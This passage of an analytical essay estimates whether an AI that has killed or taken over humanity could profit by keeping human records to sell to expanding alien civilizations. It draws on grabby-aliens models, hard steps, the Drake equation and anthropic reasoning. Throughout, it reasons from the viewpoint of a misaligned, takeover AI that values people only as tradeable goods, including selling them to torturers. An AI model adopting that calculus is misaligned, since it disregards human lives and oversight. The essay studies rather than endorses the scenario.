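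The AI would also come across civilizations that never expanded. If R civilizations like ours appear for every grabby one, the AI's territory should contain about R of them on average, or their ruins. Hanson and colleagues calculate that R must exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other such civilization has ever existed in our galaxy. Meeting one would count as contact if it were still alive and able to trade, but a buyer with one star system has almost nothing to offer an AI with a hundred thousand galaxies.

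### Our early arrival

Hanson and colleagues' main argument that grabby civilizations exist is that humans seem to have arrived too early. About 95 percent of stars will last longer than the sun, some of them two thousand times as long. If life can evolve around the long-lived ones, most of the time for completing hard steps is still to come, and the power law favours late arrivals even more. They calculate that if planets can stay habitable for a trillion years or more, less than 1 percent of advanced life should have appeared by now, for almost any number of hard steps. Grabby civilizations would explain why we are early, because they will soon fill the universe and leave no empty space for later civilizations to evolve in.

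The astronomer David Kipping prefers a simpler explanation for our early date, which is that nothing like us can evolve around red dwarfs, the small dim stars that last longest. Hanson replies that these stars would have to be almost useless for life, not just somewhat worse, and that this is hard to believe if life can take many paths, for example on planets covered by ocean. Still, Hanson and colleagues calculate that with six hard steps and no planet habitable for more than 10 billion years, our date could be as late as the 10.6th percentile for advanced life. A one-in-ten chance hardly needs a special explanation, so anyone who thinks red dwarfs are barren should take our early date as only weak evidence for the grabby aliens model.

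### Were there any hard steps?

A more basic criticism came from earth scientists and astronomers. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, preprint 2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025) considers the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the usual reason for thinking it improbable.

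They offer two other explanations for why a step might look unique. The first organisms to take it may have filled the available niche and kept later ones out. Or the step may have happened several times, but all but one of the lineages died out without leaving a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic organelles 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants and algae. Biologists know of only three species with these organelles. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody could tell that the step had happened twice.

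Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or about 9 percent of Earth's history. On this view, humans appeared fairly soon after the planet was ready for them, without beating long odds. Mills and colleagues say they haven't falsified the hard-steps model, and they accept that if the rise of oxygen was itself lucky, a version of the model survives with geological steps in place of biological ones.

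Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that any single step might well have happened only once conditions were right. He thinks their account leaves two facts unexplained. One is that the steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, with gaps about as long as the time life on Earth has left. The other is that the universe looks empty. If planets like ours regularly produce species like ours, something must almost always stop those species from expanding.

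His point about spacing is weaker than it looks. Hard steps are evenly spaced only on average, and individual gaps should vary widely. By Mills and colleagues' figures, the longest gap between the candidate steps is only two or three times the shortest. Four to six random gaps would be that even in at most about one case in ten. The hard-steps model therefore doesn't predict the pattern very well, although the alternative doesn't predict it either.

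The origin of life may also not be a hard step. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, puts the odds at 13 to 1 that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions, based on a date of 4.2 billion years ago for the last common ancestor of everything now alive. If that is right, life's early start can't be used to estimate the number of hard steps, which rules out the calculation that gave 12.5 and leaves the one that gave 3.9.

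The number of hard steps doesn't matter much for the time until contact. A rough calculation from the model's assumptions suggests that the wait would be nearly twice as long with three steps as with six, and about four times as long with one. Even the longest of these waits is only a few billion years, because the model's rate of new civilizations is based on the date when humanity appeared, not on biology.

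Hanson's point about the empty universe matters more. If there were no hard steps in our past, the universe looks empty either because a single piece of early luck makes species like ours extremely rare, or because an enormous barrier lies between us and expansion. An AI already launching probes to other galaxies has evidently passed any such barrier, but if hardly any other civilizations do, it may have no neighbours to sell to.

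### What the model says about the contact probability

In the grabby aliens model, expanding civilizations are almost certain to meet, because new ones keep appearing wherever there is empty space and none ever stops expanding. The simulations assume that the universe's expansion is slowing down. It is actually speeding up, which will eventually carry distant civilizations apart before they can meet, but at the model's typical waiting times, meetings happen long before then. Grabby civilizations would have to be hundreds or thousands of times rarer than the model implies for the universe's expansion to keep most of them apart.

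It would be a mistake to set P at 1 for that reason. If q is the probability that the model is roughly right, and P′ is the chance of contact if it is wrong, then

P ≈ q + (1 − q) × P′

The value of q need not depend on hard steps. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) leaves them out and assumes that each galaxy has a constant chance of launching self-spreading machines, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Half the universe would be full by now if the launch rate exceeded about one per million galaxies for machines spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, or one per billion galaxies for machines spreading near the speed of light. So q depends mainly on whether anyone launches such machines that often, and on whether the machines keep spreading once launched.

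A universe full of expanders might still contain few buyers. Kipping's model covers anything that spreads and leaves no room for observers like us, including machines that only copy themselves. Hanson and colleagues also allow for a civilization that destroys space itself at the speed of light. Neither could buy the records, so the AI should lower P by the share of expanders it thinks are of these kinds.

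## The chance that there is nobody to meet

In the grabby aliens model, expanding civilizations almost always meet because there are enough of them to fill the universe. But they might be so rare that the AI never meets one. Nobody has seen any sign of intelligent life beyond Earth, and P depends heavily on how strongly this suggests that expanding civilizations are rare.

### Why a high average allows an empty galaxy

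The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the absence of any sign of aliens and the number of places where they could have evolved. The Milky Way has about 300 billion stars, and a civilization determined to spread across it could do so in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Astronomers often estimate how many civilizations we should expect using the Drake equation, which multiplies seven numbers: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, the fraction of those where it becomes intelligent, the fraction of those that produce detectable signals, and how long the signals last.

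People usually estimate the number of alien civilizations by multiplying together a best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how badly this can mislead. In its toy example, a star's chance of producing a civilization is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average value of 0.1 for every factor, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, 21 percent of galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 because a few galaxies have thousands of civilizations, but the median is about nine.

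*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives each term of the Drake equation a range wide enough to cover current scientific disagreement. By far the widest range is for the origin of life, where estimates differ by tens of orders of magnitude. The paper finds a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the fact that we have detected no aliens raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent, depending on how easily we would have noticed them. In a set of questions and answers about the paper, the researchers stress that they claim only that we could be alone.

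We can't convert these figures directly into a value of P, because they are for civilizations that are detectable now, whereas the AI needs civilizations that expand, including ones that haven't started yet. But they show that a large chance of an empty universe is compatible with what biologists and astronomers know.

### Our own existence as evidence

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by counting humanity as a data point. They use the Poisson distribution, which applies when something has a great many independent chances to happen, each of them small. If the average number of civilizations in a region the size of the observable universe is n, the chance that the region has exactly k of them is

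e⁻ⁿ × nᵏ / k!

The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − e⁻ⁿ. When n is below 0.051, that chance is less than 5 percent and our existence would be a surprise, so Baak and Snoek reject those values. They apply this limit to their own reconstruction of the distribution that Sandberg and colleagues calculated. Excluding these values lowers the chance that n is below one from 26 percent to 2.4 percent.

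That is a probability about the average, and it is easy to misread as the probability that others exist. An average only just above one would still leave a good chance that we are alone. Baak and Snoek work out this case too. If n is exactly one, the chance of no civilizations is e⁻¹, or 36.8 percent, and the chance of exactly one is also 36.8 percent. That leaves 26.4 percent for two or more. We know that there is at least one, so the chance of others is

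0.264 / (1 − 0.368) ≈ 0.42

The answer falls to 2.5 percent if n is 0.051 and rises to 92.5 percent if n is 4.

The 97.6 percent figure depends on treating our existence as evidence of how often life begins. Brandon Carter, whose hard-steps argument underlies the grabby aliens model, denied that it is evidence, because we could only ever find ourselves on a planet where life began. Baak and Snoek side with a recent critic of Carter, Daniel Whitmire, who compares our existence to a coin that has landed heads many times in a row. The result is now certain, but it is still evidence that the coin is biased, because a fair coin would probably have landed differently.

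The comparison works if somebody picked the coin before tossing it, but nobody picked our region of the universe in advance. Cosmologists generally think the whole universe is much larger than the part we can observe. If so, civilizations will arise somewhere even if n is tiny, and each will find at least one civilization in its own region, namely itself. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that philosophers and statisticians dispute their premise, and they leave the evidence from our failure to detect aliens for later work.

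### Two rules for reasoning about observers

This dispute is an instance of a general disagreement about how to reason from the fact that we exist. According to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in a chosen group, called the reference class. According to the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed, which favours theories that contain more observers in your situation.

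The case where n is one shows the difference. If a small universe could have turned out in a hundred equally likely ways, about 37 of them would have no civilization, 37 would have one, 18 would have two, 6 would have three and 2 would have four or more. Only one of the hundred is real. Under SSA, you know only that it is one of the 63 with somebody in it. Of these, 26 have at least two civilizations, so your chance of company is about 26/63, the same 42 percent as before. Under SIA, you count civilizations instead of universes. The hundred universes have about a hundred civilizations between them, of which 37 are alone, so your chance of company is 63 percent.

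The rules' results differ much more when n is unknown. Suppose the average is one civilization per region under one theory and a thousand under another, and the two theories seem equally plausible. If the universe is big enough for both theories to guarantee some observers, SSA leaves the odds even, while SIA makes the second theory a thousand times more likely. Baak and Snoek's limit makes theories with low averages less likely in much the same way, because when n is small, the chance of at least one civilization is almost equal to n.

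SSA favors theories that make us typical. Suppose that in the crowded theory, nearly all civilizations arise trillions of years from now. A civilization picked at random would almost never be as early as ours, so under SSA our early date is evidence against that theory. Under SIA, only the number of civilizations in circumstances like ours matters, so the late ones make no difference.

Both rules have awkward consequences. In the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, someone who follows SIA keeps favoring the theory with more observers despite strong experimental evidence against it. SSA avoids this, but its answers depend on who belongs in the reference class, and nobody has a principled way to decide that.

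### What the rules imply about expanding civilizations

Tristan Cook applied both rules to expanding civilizations in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Cook's model has eight unknowns, including the number of hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable and the speed of expansion. It starts from one of three sets of assumptions about how common life is, then adjusts for when we appeared in the universe's history, the age of our planet and the fact that we see no expanding civilizations. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

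| Starting assumptions about life | Alone, under SIA | Alone, under SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | under 0.1 percent | 64 percent |
| Middle | under 0.1 percent | 85 percent |
| Pessimistic | under 0.1 percent | 92 percent |

The SSA column, which uses a reference class of civilizations that haven't yet expanded, contradicts Hanson and colleagues, although Cook thinks they used the same rule without saying so. SSA strongly favours Kipping's explanation for why we arrived early, which is that nothing like us can evolve around red dwarfs. In one test, Cook started with only a 0.3 percent chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. Applying SSA raised that to 55 percent, and the chance that we are alone was still 58 percent. Only someone certain from the start that long-lived planets can produce civilizations would get Hanson's result.

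Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues switched reference classes partway through. To estimate the number of hard steps, they compared us with civilizations on planets that last about as long as Earth. To show that we are early, they compared us with all civilizations. If we use the first class throughout, we aren't especially early. If we use the second, the date we appeared is evidence against there being both many hard steps and many long-lived planets, and their argument needs both. Cook seems right that the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of class.

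So under SSA, the AI's chance of finding a customer depends heavily on red dwarfs. Corbet notes in *A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025) that the James Webb Space Telescope's first searches for an atmosphere on two planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 have not been very promising. An AI with better telescopes could settle the matter and revise P.

Under SIA, expanding civilizations are common. In the scenario that best fits Cook's evidence, about 7,000 of them appear in each region the size of the observable universe. They already hold 22 percent of the volume, and the first would typically become visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years.

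Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, gets a similar result from a simpler model. Let v be the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. If we count both places and starting dates, the opportunities for a civilization to have reached us by now are v³ of the opportunities for its light to have reached us. Nobody has reached us, so none of the first kind produced a civilization. Olson assumes no prior knowledge of even the order of magnitude of the birth rate. Under SIA, the chance that none of the second kind did either is then exactly v³. The chance that at least one expanding civilization is visible somewhere in the sky is therefore

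1 − v³

This is 88 percent at half the speed of light, 49 percent at 80 percent and 3 percent at 99 percent. Since we see nobody, a believer in SIA should conclude that expansion is very fast or hard to see, and should have little doubt that it happens. Even if a search of the entire sky finds nothing, Olson's formula implies that we should still expect life expanding at half the speed of light to eventually fill about 95 percent of the universe.

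This answer is suspiciously confident given how little input it needs. Olson notes that even if we start with an uncertainty of 10¹²² orders of magnitude about how common life is, SIA narrows it to about three. Olson considers several ways the prediction could fail, such as intergalactic travel being impossible, and identifies SIA as the weakest part of the argument.

An AI might not need to choose between the rules. Cook prefers to ask how an agent should bet, given that every copy of it in the same position will bet the same way. Worlds with many civilizations tend to contain more of those copies, so an agent that cares about its copies' total gain should act as if other civilizations almost certainly exist, whatever probability it assigns to that. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that cares only about its own holdings.

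### From existence to a meeting

Other civilizations are no use to the AI if cosmic expansion prevents it from ever meeting them. Ord gives the observable universe a radius of 46.4 billion light years, measured by where its galaxies are now, and the affectable universe a radius of 16.5 billion. The affectable universe therefore has (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5 percent, of the observable universe's volume, so most of the galaxies we can see are already permanently out of reach.

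Two civilizations can still meet when neither can reach the other's home. Suppose another civilization starts 30 billion light years away, and both sides expand at almost the speed of light. Neither can ever cross the whole distance, but their frontiers meet in the middle about 40 billion years from now. If both start today, they can meet from up to 33 billion light years apart, twice the 16.5 billion that each can reach alone. A sphere with a radius of 33 billion light years has 36 percent of the volume of the observable universe, eight times the volume the AI can reach alone. If both expand at half the speed of light, the limit falls to 16.5 billion light years.

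If that sphere contains m expanding civilizations on average, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e⁻ᵐ under a Poisson distribution. The figures in the table apply if they all start expanding now. The earlier a civilization starts, the further it can reach.

| Average number of other expanders in a region the size of the observable universe | Chance of a meeting near the speed of light | Chance of a meeting at half the speed of light |
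|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 1 | 30 percent | 4 percent |
| 10 | 97 percent | 36 percent |
| 100 | over 99.9 percent | 99 percent |

Others could exist in the observable universe and still be out of reach, but only within a fairly narrow range of averages. When Cook varied the number and difficulty of the hard steps, expanding civilizations nearly always filled either almost all of space or almost none of it. Most of the uncertainty about P is therefore about whether expanding civilizations are common, and the cosmic horizon reduces P only a little.

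Anything the AI sends more than about 8 billion light years from Earth can never return or report back. The part of the AI at the border would have to handle any sale beyond that distance itself. It would need its own copy of the records, and it couldn't send the payment home.

All of these limits assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, driven by a constant density of dark energy. Ord noted in 2021 that some evidence already counted against this standard model, and further hints that dark energy is weakening have appeared since. A slight weakening would only move the limits outwards, but they would disappear if dark energy faded enough for the expansion to slow down. *Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology* explains that in a decelerating universe, our distant descendants could see galaxies beyond our horizon today. Light could eventually cross any distance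 in such a universe, and so could a frontier that never stopped.

In that case, even very rare civilizations would eventually meet, provided they lasted and there were others within a large enough volume. Every entry in the table would rise towards 100 percent, although the wait could be far longer than the 200 million to 2 billion years in the grabby aliens model. The AI would also lose less by waiting, so weakening dark energy would improve both sides of the inequality, at least for an AI that doesn't mind the delay.

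### Aliens who hide or stay at home

The models above mostly assume that expanding civilizations are easy to see and leave no room for newcomers. A civilization might instead spread without visibly changing the space it holds, either to avoid attracting enemies or to study young civilizations as they develop. Olson mentions a version in which aliens hide until late in cosmic history so as not to influence potential competitors. Staying hidden would require strict discipline, since a single faction could reveal the whole civilization, but a civilization able to hold many galaxies might also be able to control its factions. SIA favours such aliens over the visible kind because they let observers like us evolve inside their territory.

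If quiet aliens are far away, the AI meets them at a border, as it would any other aliens. If they are already here, contact comes much sooner, perhaps as soon as the AI tries to leave the solar system. A sale is then unlikely, because aliens who have been watching Earth could have scanned people themselves, and if they habitually suppress rivals, they may never let the AI build up an endowment. Nearby quiet aliens therefore raise the chance of contact but lower the buyer chance, S, by about as much.

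Other civilizations may never expand. Corbet suggests that technology levels off not far above ours, and that the galaxy has a modest number of civilizations at that level, perhaps 100,000. They might send out a few probes, then stop because the discoveries become repetitive and because self-copying machines could turn on their makers. The argument's weakest point, as Corbet acknowledges, is that it requires every one of these civilizations to make the same choice.

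If the limits of technology keep alien civilizations from spreading beyond their home stars, they would stop the AI too, and there would be no intergalactic empire with records to sell. If the aliens stay home by choice, the AI would find them as it spread through the Milky Way, within a few hundred thousand years if its probes were fast. But 100,000 civilizations with one star each would own less than a millionth of the galaxy's stars, and they could do little to stop the AI from taking them.

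### A range for P

The lower end of the range comes from SSA with pessimistic assumptions about life, which gives an 8 percent chance that we aren't alone. If a third of expanders can't trade, P is about 0.05. The upper end comes from SIA, under which other expanding civilizations almost certainly exist. If a tenth of them can't trade, P is about 0.9. Neither figure includes civilizations that don't expand, because they have little to offer.

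With equal weight on the two rules and Cook's middle assumptions, the average of 15 percent and nearly 100 percent is about 57 percent. If a fifth of expanders can't trade, P falls to a little under one half. That is a reasonable central estimate, but few people who had settled on either rule would choose it, because the two rules lead to such different estimates.

A value of P much below 0.05 would be hard to defend because it would require near-certainty that SIA is wrong. Even a 10 percent chance that SIA is right contributes about 0.09 to P. Values above 0.9 require similar confidence that SIA is right, as well as confidence that nearly all expanding civilizations can trade. The range from 0.05 to 0.9 therefore covers most defensible positions, and the break-even price differs by a factor of 18 between its two ends.

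## What share of aliens would want human records

A civilization that is able to trade with the AI may not want human records. The chance S of finding a buyer therefore depends on how many civilizations the AI meets and on q, the share of them that would pay for the records. Nobody has data on q, so any estimate has to start from why aliens might buy them.

### Why anyone would buy

An alien might buy the records to help the people in them. It would have to care about strangers who died perhaps a billion years earlier, and believe that running a record helps the person in it. In 2022 Soares imagined a similar deal with humans as the buyers. He thought that if our descendants found a weak species about to be wiped out inside an indifferent neighbour's territory, they should bargain for its safety, because war is wasteful. But a caring civilization might refuse on principle to buy from an AI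 that killed the people in the records. Regularly buying such records also rewards AIs for taking over, even though it gives them a reason to keep the records.

A civilization run by its own misaligned AI would seldom buy human records out of concern for the people recorded. Soares expects evolved species to share more values with us than AIs do, because similar processes shaped them and us. He also puts the odds at two or three to one that few advanced alien species are conscious. A civilization without conscious experience might see no reason to rescue a stored mind.

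Scientific interest requires much less of the buyer. Any civilization that expects to meet more neighbours benefits from predicting them, and records of a species that evolved separately and then built an AI that took over thousands of galaxies would be useful evidence. Since prediction helps with almost any goal, a misaligned AI would want this evidence as much as any other buyer. But a buyer might need only a small sample of people, or a summary of the seller's findings, and each buyer may already have thousands of species like ours, or their ruins, in its own territory. The seller may also hold some records back, because data on the people who built and trained it could help a buyer predict how the seller bargains.

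An alien collector or zookeeper would have to want originals, because an alien that only liked fascinating minds could make more fascinating ones than ours. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared this to satisfying the wish for a pet with a plush toy. But someone who cares about an object's history won't accept a substitute, just as an art collector won't knowingly pay full price for a perfect forgery. Humans often have this preference. Soares imagined our descendants clearing away a worthless self-copying plague and keeping some of it in museums. A misaligned AI could pick up the same preference from its makers' culture, but only by accident.

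Other buyers would harm the people they bought. Greenblatt mentions that someone might use humans to threaten a third party that cares about them, and thinks this would probably be worse for the humans than death. Such a buyer needs no feelings about humans, so it could easily be another misaligned AI. But the threat works only if somebody within reach cares about humans and gives in to threats. Where such a civilization exists, the AI holding the records could probably sell to it directly, so these buyers add little to S. Some aliens might also value cruelty for its own sake. Soares thinks conscious sadists are fairly rare, although humans show that evolution can produce them. A seller that cares only about the price would be as willing to sell to a torturer as to a rescuer who paid the same.

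### How common is concern for strangers?

In his 2022 picture of alien life, Soares guessed that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He called his numbers rough, unstable and off-the-cuff. He thinks controlling AI is hard but not extremely hard, and that many species will be smarter or better coordinated than humans when they face the problem. A species with a hive mind, for instance, wouldn't need to rush. He would have guessed lower if humans, the only such species we can observe, didn't seem so set on destroying themselves.

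The AI in this scenario also has the evidence that its own makers failed. Suppose someone initially thinks the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at 100 percent. Their average estimate is one third, and it rises to one half after they see one species fail. Soares already expected humans to fail, so his figure probably includes most of this evidence. Someone who was more hopeful about humans should raise their estimate more.

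Soares's best guess is that most aliens would not be glad to meet us. By this he meant that they would have given up galaxies to stop humans from ever reaching space, so that they could have our galaxies too. That guess is about rivals for territory, and people in storage take up almost no territory, so an alien could resent the AI as a neighbour and still buy from it. His guess about trade is more relevant here. He thinks many species would trade with us grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, while a smaller fraction, which he didn't quantify, would be friendly.

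He gave evolutionary reasons for expecting wide concern to be uncommon. For it to evolve, individuals have to depend on more than their relatives, or their concern will be limited to kin. They also have to be too stupid to calculate exactly which favours will benefit them, so that general goodwill serves them better than judging each case. And they have to develop advanced technology soon after reaching that stage, before natural selection reduces the goodwill. A species that spent ten million years at roughly human intelligence might have lost it.

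Christiano argued with Soares in 2023 about whether an AI would be kind, and part of his case applies to aliens. He was confident that humans, the only intelligent species we have seen, would use much more than a millionth of their resources to protect the interests of weaker creatures. Natural selection barely acts against kindness at such low levels, so whether a species has it depends on accidents of how its mind works. Yudkowsky had listed about ten features of human history that made people kind, and Christiano took him to mean that perhaps 5 percent of alien species would be kind. Christiano thought the length of the list suggested that kindness was more common than that. If ten features each add a little kindness, other species will have different features that also add a little, and the totals will tend to average out. Humans would be more likely to be unusual if their kindness came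 from a single accident. One reader of the exchange wrote that it had raised their estimate to somewhat above 5 percent.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the causes of kindness add up or multiply. Christiano treats them as contributions to a total, so lacking one makes little difference. Soares's three conditions look more like requirements. If each condition independently holds for a third of species, one species in 27 meets all three. Nobody knows enough about how human kindness evolved to say which description is better.

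Greenblatt argues that a tiny fraction of alien civilizations could be enough to pay for human survival, if each cared enough to spend a non-trivial share of its resources on it. He finds it very likely that some powerful beings care about such things, since aliens more competent than us may have kept control of their AIs. But he finds it plausible that nearly everyone has better things to spend their resources on.

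Even a civilization that cares very little might pay something. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most human societies would spend far more than that on each of many goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. If alien civilizations have goals as varied as ours, most of them may contain some faction willing to buy human records at a very low price. Counting all of these as buyers makes S high, but then the price V has to be an average that includes their low offers. Multiplying this larger S by the price a rescuer would pay would greatly exaggerate the expected payoff.

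### From a share to a chance

Suppose the AI meets N civilizations and each has the same chance q of wanting the records, whatever the others want. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − q)ᴺ, so

S = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is 0.05 and N is 15, the chance that everyone refuses is 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46, and S is about 0.54. With 11 neighbours, the typical number in the grabby aliens model, S is 0.43. If two of the 11 are replicators that can't trade, N is 9 and S is 0.37.

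Now suppose that the neighbours' wishes have a common cause, and that q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1. The average is still 0.05. If q is 0, nobody wants humans, and having 15 neighbours doesn't help. If q is 0.1, the chance of finding a buyer is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 0.79. S is the average of these two chances, about 0.40.

The share of aliens who would buy human records, q, might be known to be 0.05, or it might be equally likely to be 0 or 0.1. The first neighbour has a 5 percent chance of buying in either case. If q is known to be 0.05, the eleventh also has a 5 percent chance, even if the first ten refused. If q could be 0 or 0.1, ten refusals make 0 more likely, and the eleventh neighbour's chance falls to 2.6 percent.

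| What the AI believes about q | Average q | S with 11 neighbours | S with 15 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Even chance of 0 or 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| One chance in ten of 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Between a millionth and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The last row is probably closest to what anyone knows. Its average q is higher than in the other rows, but its S is only about half what the simple formula gives with q fixed at 0.05. Relying on the average is misleading here, as it is in the Drake equation.

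The neighbours' wishes probably have common causes. If wide concern for others rarely survives evolution, it will be rare everywhere. The difficulty of making an AI do what its makers want presumably depends on facts about learning and intelligence that are the same in every galaxy. If designed minds are better than originals for every scientific purpose, no scientists anywhere need the originals. Every neighbour has also reached the AI's border by expanding fast for a very long time, which may favour civilizations that put all their resources into expansion.

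Long reflection may well also lead many species to the same view of how much existing beings matter. A commenter in the 2023 exchange between Christiano and Soares expected to end up caring about all possible minds, without giving special weight to those that already exist. An alien with that view would have little reason to pay for humans when it could create minds it liked better. Christiano didn't believe that people would give up nearly all their concern for existing beings, however long they reflected.

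Greenblatt accepts that there is such a link. If he learned that humans, on reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, he would be less hopeful both about aliens paying and about AIs being kind of their own accord. The AI should therefore spread its belief over several values of q, as in the lower rows of the table. This is also the cautious choice, because uncertainty about q that all the neighbours share can only lower S for a given average q. When q is high, raising it further adds little to S, so worlds with many buyers can't make up for worlds with none.

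### Are humans too narrow a target?

Aliens could want countless things, so it is very unlikely that they would want humans exactly as we are. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made this argument and suggested that aliens might respect our wishes about as much as we respect those of trees. Soares has a similar doubt about kind aliens. In 2023 he guessed that humans who met a young alien species would try to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply grant its wishes. Aliens might likewise want to improve us in ways we would hate.

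The objection is a strong argument against expecting a pleasant future for the recorded people, but a weaker one against the sale, because a buyer who plans to alter people still needs a record to start from. The same record would also suit a rescuer, a zookeeper or a historian. The commenter argued for uploads on much the same grounds, saying the AI could trade them to the widest variety of beings. If a customer wanted the whole solar system as it used to be, the AI could rebuild it later.

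A civilization that collects a specimen of every intelligent species, or tries to rescue the victims of every AI takeover, will want human records as soon as it hears of them, even if it had no prior interest in humans in particular. In 2023, Christiano answered a related objection, that humans who expect kindness are mistaking one of their own quirks for something universal. He pointed out that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will spare it. Expecting aliens to like our art would be projecting a human quirk, but every species faces the question of how the strong treat the weak.

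Greenblatt makes the stronger claim that respect for what existing beings actually want is fairly natural for a mind, since humans give it some weight even though nobody aimed for it. His critics replied that he was generalizing from one example. They are right that one example isn't enough to distinguish a q of 0.3 from a q of 0.03. But it makes a q of one in a billion harder to believe, because a civilization run by present-day humans would almost certainly buy records of an extinct alien species if the price were low, at least for a museum.

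### A range for the buyer chance

Greenblatt puts the chance that trade would give AIs a reason to keep humans alive at about 75 percent, provided that the AIs care about such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome. His figure includes bargains with beings the AI never meets, so it isn't an estimate of S. Soares, replying to him in 2025, thought the sale of human backups to aliens was too specific an outcome to be more likely than not. The commenter who raised the narrow-target objection would have put the chance that trade saves us from something like death at less than 1 percent if they hadn't made a general allowance for being wrong.

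A simple way to combine these views is to consider three cases: wanting human records is common (q = 0.3), rare (q = 0.03) or practically unknown. With eleven neighbours, S is 0.98 in the common case and 0.28 in the rare case. The weights in the table are guesses meant to represent a sceptic, someone undecided and an optimist.

| View | Common | Rare | Practically unknown | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
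| Sceptical | 2 percent | 10 percent | 88 percent | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 25 percent | 35 percent | 40 percent | 0.34 |
| Optimistic | 75 percent | 20 percent | 5 percent | 0.79 |

The undecided view has an average q of nearly 9 percent, which would give an S of 0.63 if the neighbours were independent. A reasonable range for S is therefore 0.05 to 0.8, with a central estimate of about one third. The sceptic's figure could be even lower, since it comes almost entirely from the 12 percent chance that anyone wants human records.

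## What a buyer might pay

The price V is harder to estimate than the cost or the two probabilities, because nobody has ever sold one species to another. V could be anything from a fraction of a star to several galaxies, but what the two sides could exchange and what each would do without a deal put some limits on it.

### What aliens could pay with

Two civilizations that have never met share no currency. John Hickman, a professor of international studies, concluded that even between neighbouring stars, distance would limit nearly all trade to intangible goods and threaten both the use of a common currency and the enforcement of debts (quoted in Gizmodo). Marginal Revolution's blog post about his ideas, *How easy would it be to trade with aliens?* (2008), suggests digital entertainment and scientific information as possible goods.

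The AI has an advantage over Hickman's traders, because it meets its customers at a border where both sides already hold stars. A buyer can pay by giving up territory there. Suppose the AI holds a million galaxies, which at the density implied by Ord's figures would fill a ball about 600 million light years in radius. If one of its eleven neighbours pulls its stretch of border back by a distance d, the AI's territory grows by a fraction of about

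3d / (11 × radius)

To pay a trillionth of the AI's endowment, the neighbour would have to pull its border back by an average of 0.002 light years, less than a thousandth of the distance from the sun to the nearest star. In practice it would hand over particular stars, which is also the easiest way to pay in energy or matter because nobody has to move anything.

A buyer could also pay with knowledge, which is even easier to deliver and which the buyer keeps after sharing it. A technique that lets the AI get a trillionth more use out of its matter is worth about a trillionth of the AI's unused endowment. But two civilizations that have both done science for hundreds of millions of years may have discovered all the same techniques. The buyer is more likely to have news that the AI lacks, such as who lives on the far side of the buyer's territory.

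### Penalties as a form of payment

The AI might also benefit from preserving humans even if no one gives it anything in exchange. Some civilizations might attack AIs that wiped out their makers, or exclude them from alliances. If preserving humans prevents this, the losses the AI avoids count towards V. The AI can't know in advance how its neighbours will judge it, and it can't undo an extinction, so preserving people could be a useful precaution that takes few resources. Living creators would also be evidence of restraint that outsiders could see without inspecting the AI's mind.

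This argument has several weaknesses. Powerful civilizations may care about humans roughly as much as governments care about each other's farm animals, enough to protest sometimes but rarely enough to go to war. If preserving people takes almost no resources, doing it is very weak evidence of the AI's character. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the people are well, and faking their welfare could be easier than providing it. And if AIs can safely inspect each other's minds after all, they don't need this indirect evidence.

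The argument is even weaker for records. An AI that killed everyone but kept scans of them has shown little restraint, so aliens who punish AIs for killing everyone might still punish it.

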